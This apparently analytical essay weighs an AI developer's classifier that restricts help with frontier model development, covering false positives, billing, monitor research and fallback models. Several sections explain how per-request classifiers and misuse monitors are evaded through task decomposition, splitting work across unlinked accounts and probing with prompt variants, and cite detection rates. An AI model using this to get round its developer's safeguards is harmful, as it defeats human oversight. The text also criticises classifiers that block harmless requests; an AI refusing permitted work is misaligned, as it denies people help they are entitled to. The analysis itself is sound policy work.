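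This is the clearest published case of a restriction harming general coding, and it came from a single reported bypass that had exposed nothing new. The same thing could happen with AI research. If a rival found a wording that got a request for help with a large training run past the classifier, Anthropic could train the classifier to catch that wording, and the classifier would probably then also catch some ordinary questions about machine learning.

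Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, so an attacker who slips slightly past the boundary still gets nothing dangerous. A wide margin makes sense when one missed request could help somebody attack a power grid, but it is harder to justify for distributed training, where a missed request would save a rival a few hours' work at most.

The biology update of 7 August instead loosened restrictions, cutting biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules before retraining the classifier. After the update, people could ask Fable 5 to explain a lab result or a symptom, and doctors got more help with clinical work.

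The update is good evidence that a developer can fix a badly drawn restriction in about two months. But such a large improvement was possible because the original classifier blocked even schoolchildren's questions, which are easy to distinguish from weapons research. Anthropic says it already allows equally basic questions about AI research. The AI research requests it still restricts are more like professional biology, which the update left blocked. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic advises drug developers not to rely on Fable for now.

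### The position in December

Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 now all screen for frontier LLM development. Opus 5 answers the requests they flag and does not screen for it. In June, Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, so the help customers get with these requests has improved along with Anthropic's second-best models.

A flag affects more than one answer. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user manually switches back. Switching back may not work, because the flagged request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. The user may have to edit that request first. Users can also turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead.

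Companies that call the model from their own software have to set up the fallback themselves. Otherwise, the model returns a refusal and the job stops. The refusal includes its category, so anyone who runs a large coding test without a fallback could count how many stops the frontier LLM development classifier caused. There seems to be no published count.

Anthropic bills customers for these flags. In cybersecurity, a request that a classifier stops before the model has written anything is free. In biology, distillation and frontier LLM development, the customer pays for it, and pays again if Opus 5 answers. (Anthropic gives a credit for part of the cost of making the second model read the conversation afresh.)

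Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic. If Anthropic charges for the input of flagged requests at that rate, each flag costs 80 cents when an agent has read 100,000 tokens of code, in addition to the cost of the answer it does get. This would be a minor expense for a company but could be a significant one for a student whose work keeps triggering the classifier.

Anthropic charges for these requests "to disrupt coordinated attacks", in which attackers probe a classifier with many variations of a prompt. At the same assumed rate, 10,000 probes of 1,000 tokens each would cost $80. That might discourage a hobbyist, but it would be negligible for a company that can afford 20,000 chips.

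Anthropic's other justification is that false-positive rates are lowest in the categories it bills for, as of September. This is the only public statement about the accuracy of the frontier LLM development classifier in its visible form, and it gives only a ranking. The classifier's false-positive rate could be 0.001% or 1%, as long as it is lower than the rate in cybersecurity, where Anthropic tells Fable users to expect frequent fallbacks.

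A classifier's false-positive rate also depends on what Anthropic counts as a false positive. In the September system card, Anthropic defined false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", and mentioned separately that the classifiers would still block some harmless requests out of caution. In the biology announcement, it also counted harmless requests inside the safety margin as false positives. Under the September definition, a classifier could block the university group's training program every time, making the model useless to the group, and still have a false-positive rate of zero, provided that Anthropic intended it to block programs like that.

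### OpenAI and Google

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI or Google restricts the same kind of help. OpenAI evidently doesn't block all such work, since its GPT-5.6 Sol took part in Epoch AI's post-training experiment. However, that experiment was much smaller than a frontier training run and didn't involve designing chips or connecting thousands of them.

That result can't rule out a hidden restriction, because Fable 5 would also have completed the task during its first two days, and Epoch would have seen only a disappointing score. It also isn't evidence about Google. Anthropic has begun working with Google, Amazon and Microsoft on a shared scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, but the draft covers cyberattacks and doesn't commit any of them to limiting help with AI research.

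## What a restricted developer can still get done

Even if Anthropic's classifier flagged every request that is recognisably frontier LLM development, the rival with 20,000 chips could still get plenty of help from Claude. Its engineers might routinely ask for a program that removes duplicate web pages, a fix for a crash that happens when a disk fills up, or a chart comparing two experiments. Search companies, web shops and universities ask for the same things. These jobs become frontier research only when the rival combines the results.

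### Why one request isn't enough to judge

Task decomposition means dividing a project into parts that each look ordinary alone. It limits any classifier that sees one request at a time, because the property Anthropic wants to restrict belongs to the whole project. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival sends 50 requests a week for the duplicate-removing program and everyone else sends 5,000, all in similar words. The classifier can either flag all 5,050, with a precision of about 1%, or flag none.

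Most research on decomposition concerns weapons and cyberattacks, where someone splits a task into parts because a model would refuse the whole task. A rival AI company doesn't need to plan this, because its engineers already divide every large software project into small jobs, which produces a pattern that is hard to detect.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how hard it is to detect misuse in biology and cybersecurity when a harmful task is divided into parts. They used AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A small safety classifier scored 0.71 on ordinary attempts to get past safeguards, but only 0.60 on the parts of divided tasks. Training it on examples of exactly these kinds raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Even then,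 it ranked about one in four pairs incorrectly when the task was divided.

### Judging a whole conversation

The obvious defence is to examine several of a user's requests together. Brown and colleagues had a model read up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts at once. With a larger model, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users, but with the small trained classifier it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Precision still fell when harmful prompts made up a smaller share of a user's history. This suggests the defence would be less precise for AI research, since most of the rival's requests are ordinary.

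Those models are old by now. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, ran newer ones on 1,165 artificial conversations in which a user gives an agent a task in pieces, typically seven. About half of the tasks were harmful. Each monitor (a system that watches an interaction and flags trouble) could flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. A flag counted as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal:

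| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag timely |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| All the requests so far, taken together | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given everything so far | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious extracts from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helps, but nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. In AI research, these steps include collecting text and setting up a few machines, and most people who do them never go on to build a frontier model.

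A false-positive rate of 10% is also far too high for a product. Pramod and colleagues warn against treating their AUC scores as evidence that these monitors are ready to screen real traffic.

A monitor that reads the model's internal activity may do better. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a small one that follows an agent's whole session. With the monitors set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a large language model that read the text. It reduced the system's output speed by only 0.6%. But they trained it on more than a million labelled passages about cyber misuse, and there seems to be no such collection for AI research.

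AI research is slow, which helps the defender. A late flag is nearly useless against a cyberattack, which may be over in an afternoon, but a frontier training project takes months. A company that recognised one after three weeks could still withhold most of the help, and its staff would have time to read the flagged requests together and ask the customer about them.

### Several accounts

All of this assumes that the requests come from one account. An AI company's employees may have many accounts, whether or not they are trying to hide.

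*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that works across accounts. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score, then groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. The monitor causes no noticeable delay for about 99% of traffic.

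Researchers hid cyberattack campaigns among ordinary coding and web sessions. With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, a monitor that reviews multiple sessions together detected 81–87% of campaigns at false-positive rates of 2.4–3.1%. An ordinary monitor, which reviews one session at a time, detected 75% at 2.7%. With a hundred times as many harmless conversations, the multi-session monitor detected 66% and the ordinary one 55%, both at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%.

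That is a real improvement, but at that last rate the monitor would interrupt about 400 harmless conversations in a stream of 27,200 harmless and 272 harmful ones. A campaign also counted as caught if the monitor refused just one harmful request, which wouldn't necessarily stop the campaign. Brown and colleagues conclude that their method helps but doesn't solve the problem.

Grouping requests would probably work less well for AI research. The university group, the safety team and the rival use the same libraries and run into the same bugs, so their requests would land in the same groups even though the three are unrelated. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when a service can't tell which accounts belong together, none of ten policies stopped tasks split across accounts without blocking too many ordinary requests. They suggest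 remedies such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaking its rules by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. Anthropic did find the accounts, so linking them is possible. But collecting a model's answers on that scale presumably leaves a clearer trail than a few hundred engineers asking for help with bugs.

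For cybersecurity, OpenAI has started to judge accounts as well as requests. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI has improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations. It refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and monitors more of their activity. The announcement includes no detection or false-positive rates for this, and OpenAI warns that the safeguards may sometimes block legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

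The same approach could suit AI research better than a rule about topics. A developer that knew which accounts belonged to the rival could refuse them help with distributed training, or with everything, and still help the university. General coding help would hardly be affected. It would be hard, though, to find out who the customers are and to decide which AI companies count as rivals.

### The cost in privacy

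Comparing requests over time requires storing them. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and then discarding it isn't enough. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models under the retention rule.

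The rule is particularly awkward for an AI company, because its prompts may contain unpublished research and a competitor keeps them for 30 days. Anthropic says it never trains on business customers' data without permission, but the customer has to trust that claim. Thirty days is also only a third of the rival's 90-day training run.

OpenAI offers some customers zero data retention, under which it keeps no prompts or answers. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the existing checks for those customers judge each interaction separately. In August OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across related interactions while the data stays with the customer or in storage that only the customer has keys to. OpenAI's staff would learn what type of activity the system flagged but wouldn't see the text.

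Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, due to roll out in phases from this autumn. Until then, eligible customers can have zero data retention on the Fable models, according to Anthropic's help page. Under the new arrangement, flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This makes sense for a bank whose login details have been stolen, but very little sense for frontier LLM development, because a rival developer's security team would be warned about its own company's work. Anthropic's examples of what the system looks for are cyber and biological misuse and stolen credentials, not AI research.

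### How much speed a restriction takes away

If monitoring doesn't close the gap, what matters is how much the rival loses when Claude declines only some of its work. Suppose AI makes work s times as fast, except for a share b of the original work, which a restriction blocks and which some other tool makes f times as fast. If the jobs follow one another, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − b)/s + b/f).

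A project that would take 100 days without AI would take about 33 if AI made all the work three times as fast. Suppose a restriction stops the model from helping with 20% of the work, and a fallback model does that part twice as fast as people would. The other 80 days of work shrink to 26.7 and the restricted 20 shrink to 10, so the project takes 36.7 days and the overall speed-up is about 2.7. If the restricted part gets no AI help, the project takes 46.7 days and the speed-up is about 2.1.

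| Share of the work blocked | Speed-up if the fallback doubles speed | Speed-up if there is no help |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has published the share of a frontier lab's work that Anthropic's classifier would flag. But they show why a narrow restriction can spare ordinary programmers and still leave most of the help in place. To cut the rival's speed-up to 1.5, a developer would have to completely block half of the rival's work, including much that many other customers also need done.

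The effect on research is even smaller if experiments also need computing power. Under Cotra's assumption that output grows with the square root of labour, a drop in labour from 3 to 2.7 slows algorithmic progress by about 5%, and a drop to 2.1 slows it by about 15%.

Better AI makes a complete block more effective. If AI made all work ten times as fast, blocking AI help on 20% of the work, with no fallback, would cut the overall speed-up to 3.6 times, and no improvement in the model could raise it above 5 times. But fallback models improve as well. If a fallback made the blocked work five times as fast, the overall speed-up would still be 8.3 times.

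### When the blocked part is a bottleneck

The formula assumes that jobs are done one after another, but real teams work in parallel. Suppose a training run can start only when one team has prepared the data and another has written the kernels. Without AI, the data takes 60 days and the kernels take 20. If AI makes both jobs three times as fast, the data takes 20 days and the kernels about 7, so the run can start after 20 days. If a restriction then removes all help with kernels, they take 20 days again, which uses more of the engineers' time but doesn't delay the run.

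If the kernels instead take 60 days without AI and the data takes 20, the run again starts after 20 days with AI. Without help on kernels it starts after 60, so the developer loses the whole speed-up even though the model still helps with everything else.

A restriction is therefore most effective when it covers a job that all the others depend on and that the rival can't do another way. Writing kernels for an unusual chip could be such a job. A company that has bought the chips but can't find anyone to program them might never finish, while a company that designs its own chips probably employs people who can write the kernels.

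Programming isn't always the bottleneck. Once the 90-day run has started, better code can prevent stalls, but the rival mostly has to wait.

### Other models

The value of f in the formula depends on the best tool the rival can get. Anthropic still answers flagged requests with a slightly weaker Claude model. The rival could also switch quickly to OpenAI's or Google's best models, which were about level with Claude on Epoch's index in October. Neither company is known to restrict this kind of help.

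The rival can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own chips, without the model developer's classifiers or monitoring. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used scores on a general index to calculate how far these models lag behind closed ones. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, matched a score that Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

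On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its restriction, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. By this general measure, anyone could download a better model a little under five months after Fable 5's launch.

The delay may be longer for AI research, because it varies with the skill and the test:

- Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index.
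- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of task that models can complete. (Mozilla campaigns for open models.)
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer delay in cybersecurity.
- *How far behind are open models?* reports 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, so public scores may flatter open models.

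In TasteVal's recent trend, the computing needed to get the same experimental results doubles for every 4.6 points a model is behind on Epoch's index. A model 8 points behind would therefore need about 3.3 times as much, though the uncertainty in the trend allows anything from about 1.9 to 6 times. That's a substantial handicap if the rival's progress is limited by experiments, but it matters much less for fixing a crash, which either model can probably do.

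### The case for a delay

A partial restriction that stops nobody can still be worth having, because it can give Anthropic more of the time it wants for safety work. In the example with 20% of the work blocked, a project that would have taken the rival 12 months takes 13.2 months with the fallback and 16.8 months with no help. Even the fallback's delay of about five weeks might be enough to test a model properly or finish a safeguard.

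Working around the restriction also costs money, because a developer may have to run its own open model, hire more kernel engineers or manage a second supplier. These are minor expenses for a company with 20,000 chips, but a smaller developer might give up on the blocked work. That could be an advantage if the smaller developer is a careless company, or a drawback if it is a safety team.

The argument is weaker for the frontier. Anthropic's own researchers keep the full model, so the restriction doesn't delay the next Claude. If Anthropic is ahead, the most capable models arrive just as soon, and the extra weeks only extend its lead. A longer lead helps if the companies behind are less careful, or if Anthropic uses it to slow down.
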